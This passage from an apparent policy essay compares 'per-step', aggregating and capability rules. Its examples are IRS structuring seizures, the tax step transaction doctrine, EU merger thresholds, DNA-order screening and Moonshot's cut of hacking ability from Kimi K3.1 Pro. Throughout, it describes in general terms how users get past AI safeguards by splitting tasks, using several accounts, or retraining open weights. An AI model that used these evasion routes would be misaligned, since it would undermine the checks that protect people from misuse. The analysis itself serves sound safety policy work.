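| Lawful money, but a tax violation | 21 |
| Illegal money or another illegal activity | 26 |
| Not enough information to tell | 23 |

Of the 278 cases the auditors could classify, 252 (91%) involved legally earned money. Even if the money in all 23 unclear cases had come from crime, the share would be 84%. The government kept $17.1 million from the 231 cases in the first row, an average of about $74,000 each.

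The owners may still have been guilty of structuring, which is an offence wherever the money came from, so the 91% is not a false positive rate. But Congress wanted the reports as a way to find launderers, tax evaders and other criminals. Only 47 of the 278 seizures served that purpose, a precision of 17%.

The investigators relied mainly on patterns of deposits and withdrawals, and usually interviewed the owner only after seizing the money. A grocer whose insurance covers at most $10,000 of cash in the shop might deposit $9,000 whenever the till fills up, and her bank statements would look just like a launderer's. In 54 of the investigations TIGTA reviewed, the owners gave a realistic explanation or defence, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners with lawful money pursued her case to a judgment, and she won because the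 government had missed a deadline.

The IRS stopped most seizures of this kind in October 2014. The number of structuring investigations with civil seizures, which had already been falling, dropped from 171 in the 2014 fiscal year to 22 in the next. The IRS later invited owners to apply for their money back, and Congress wrote a similar limit on seizures into law in 2019. The government changed what it did to people whose transactions looked suspicious, but it kept the aggregation rule, so banks still had to add up cash transactions and report them.

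AI companies can make the same separation. Serious offenders are rare among their users, so a company that suspended accounts on a pattern alone would probably do much worse than 17%. Asking the user for an explanation first would have little downside when a short delay does no harm.

Enforcing an aggregation rule is expensive even if nobody loses their savings. A later TIGTA report found that the IRS programme for checking compliance with the reporting law had spent about $97 million to assess about $39 million in penalties. Penalties are a poor measure of the programme's value, because reports may also deter launderers. However, the IRS's criminal investigators declined most of the cases the programme referred to them, which is stronger evidence against it.

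PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer. A higher threshold would spare more grocers from being reported, but it would also let a launderer move more money in each step without a report.

### Linked steps in tax and merger law

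Under the step transaction doctrine, a court can tax a series of linked steps as if the taxpayer had gone directly from the beginning to the end, without having to convict anyone. The Tax Adviser quotes the US Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only because the detour changes the tax.

Suppose a woman wants to sell a building to a developer, and her brother pays tax at a lower rate. She gives him the building on Monday, he sells it to the developer on Tuesday, and on Wednesday he gives her the money. Courts have three tests for deciding whether to treat this as a sale by the woman:

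| Test | What the court asks | The building |
|---|---|---|
| End result | Were the steps parts of a single plan to reach a particular outcome? | Yes, if the siblings planned all three steps |
| Mutual interdependence | Would one step have been pointless without the others? | Yes, if she gave him the building only so that he could sell it |
| Binding commitment | At the first step, was there already a legal obligation to take the later one? | No, unless a contract already required the sale |

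*Step Transaction Doctrine Explained*, a law-firm guide, compares each step under the end-result test to a cog in a wheel. The binding-commitment test is the easiest to avoid, because the siblings only have to leave their plan out of any contract, but courts have seldom applied it. The law firm Wood LLP says courts and the IRS also consider the time between steps. If the brother had rented out the building for three years before selling it, a court would have much less reason to treat the gift and the sale as one transaction.

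Tax Notes describes a dispute between Super Market Developers and the IRS. The company treated a deal as a sale of the assets of its subsidiary, Weston, and claimed a capital loss of about $2.35 million. The IRS argued that the company had really liquidated Weston, for which the tax code allowed no loss. The courts treated the steps of the deal as a single transaction and agreed with the IRS.

The step transaction doctrine works fairly well in tax because a court can apply it years later. Taxpayers have to file returns and keep records, so a judge can examine the whole series of steps and order the taxpayer to pay what they would have owed if the steps had been treated as one transaction. An AI company can't usefully wait to review the steps when the harm is irreversible.

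The main drawback is uncertainty, because the three tests can give different results for the same building, and an honest family may not know in advance which test a court will choose.

EU merger law avoids most of this uncertainty by using a fixed period. Companies must notify the European Commission of a merger if their turnover is above certain thresholds. One common threshold requires at least two of the companies to each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. If a company sells part of its business, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side.

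A seller could therefore split a business with €400 million of EU turnover into halves and sell them separately to the same buyer, so that neither half reached €250 million. Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation prevents this by treating deals between the same parties within two years as a single merger that takes place on the date of the last deal.

Nobody has to prove that the companies meant to avoid the threshold, so the rule also affects a buyer who was pleased with the first half and honestly decided a year later to buy the second. That buyer usually faces paperwork, fees and some delay, which is mild compared with losing $74,000. The companies can escape the rule by waiting more than two years, but few would want to leave a business half sold for that long. Lawyers can tell their clients exactly when the period ends because the merger rule specifies its length, unlike the AI Act's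 clause against "minor delays".

Two years is a practical period for adding mergers together because they are rare and well documented. To link requests over two years, an AI company would have to keep conversations far longer than the usual 30 days.

### DNA orders from several suppliers

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, almost always for legitimate research. Since 2010, US guidance has recommended that suppliers check both the order and the customer before shipping. A supplier that examines each order separately has the same weakness as a filter that judges each message separately. If it also keeps a history for each customer, it can compare that customer's orders, but it can't see the ones placed with competitors.

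Several proposals would address this with shared records. Suppliers could send order information, perhaps in encrypted form, to a common screening service that checks orders from different suppliers together. This is similar to the private comparison of user lists that AI companies could try, and it has similar problems. A drug company's orders may reveal what it is working on, so it will want strong guarantees about who can read the records. Ordinary laboratories also buy from more than one supplier because of price or delivery times, so using several is weak evidence of bad intent. The service also can't check orders from suppliers that don't take part.

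DNA suppliers do have some advantages over AI companies. They ship a physical product to an address, which makes it harder for customers to stay anonymous. They can also hold an order for a day while a specialist reviews it. Most researchers would barely notice that delay, but people would stop using a chatbot that took a day to give each answer.

### Removing dangerous material from training

All these rules that add steps together need someone who can observe the steps, and no company can observe what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. A developer who plans to release such a model can instead try to make it worse at the dangerous task itself. If that works, dividing the task into steps or spreading it over several accounts won't help a user get around the restriction.

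The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to restrict hacking ability itself in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company kept general coding material but removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the reinforcement-learning tasks, in which a model practises and learns from its results.

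Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test covered recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and gave the models three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
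| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That could matter for an attack that needs several exploits in a row. If each exploit failed independently at these rates, a chain of three would work 74% of the time without the cuts and 53% with them. An attacker could raise both figures by retrying.

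Even so, the released model is far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the effect measurable but limited, and points out that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

The likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skills. Moonshot had not set out to train a model to hack, according to Maier. The ability grew as the company scaled up training, and Moonshot traced it to security content in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Yet most of the ability remained when Moonshot removed both. A model that can read unfamiliar code, work out why it crashes and test a fix already has much of what it needs to write an exploit. Filtering training data therefore has much the same problem as filtering messages, because the remaining pieces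 are harmless individually and the model can combine them.

The experiment doesn't show how well a more thorough removal would work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. A developer who filtered the data from the start might get a larger reduction. Filtering might also work better for a subject that depends more on specialised facts and less on general skill, since ordinary text would do less to replace the missing material.

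The cuts seem to affect ordinary programmers only slightly. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A coding score for the version without the cuts would measure the effect directly. Security teams probably lose more, because they also write exploits, for instance to prove that a flaw in their own software is serious enough to fix. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, but the cuts make its model somewhat worse at part of that work.

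Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The cuts appear to have lowered K3.1 Pro's rank among open models. It scored below DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test, but would have scored above it without the cuts.

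A limit of this kind moves whenever another company releases a stronger model. A model that scored too high to release safely in July could be acceptable in October, even if software owners had fixed no more flaws in the meantime. The limit also gives developers little reason to hold back once a competitor has gone ahead. In July, the British and American government testing institutes found the previous model, K3, significantly below the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Three months later, even its trimmed successor solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's test.

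People who have the weights can also try to restore what Moonshot removed, by training the model further on security material or by giving it the relevant documents as it works. This takes more effort and skill than rewording a request, but Moonshot can't stop them or withdraw the model.

Governments can also write capability rules. Baptista reports that in October China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Officials would have to decide whether a general coding model counts as such a tool. The rule would cover most strong coding models if an 81% score on exploit tasks is enough to qualify, but it would miss Kimi K3.1 Pro if only products sold for hacking count.

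### Comparing the three designs

| Design | What someone must observe | Honest people it affects | How people evade it in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step rule | The current step | Those whose single request looks dangerous | By dividing the task into ordinary-looking steps |
| Aggregating rule | Who took each step, and what they did before | Those whose normal work resembles a split task | By waiting until the period ends, or by using other accounts or providers |
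| Capability rule | What the model can do, or what the person achieved | Those with a good use for the same ability | By using another model, or by restoring what the developer removed |

A per-step rule is still the easiest and fastest to apply, and it makes most sense when one step does most of the harm. Rules that add the steps together suit cases where each step is harmless but someone can reliably link them, as a bank can with deposits at its own branches. How much these rules hurt honest people depends less on how the steps are added up than on what happens after a match. For example, adding up transactions can lead to a seizure that ruins a grocer, or only to a merger notification.

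Of the designs in the table, only capability rules can still work when nobody observes the user. They are hard to apply precisely because a model needs the same skill to repair a program as to attack one. A company that runs its own model can reduce this problem by giving verified security professionals access to the restricted capability. Moonshot couldn't make that exception in a public release because defenders and attackers download the same file.
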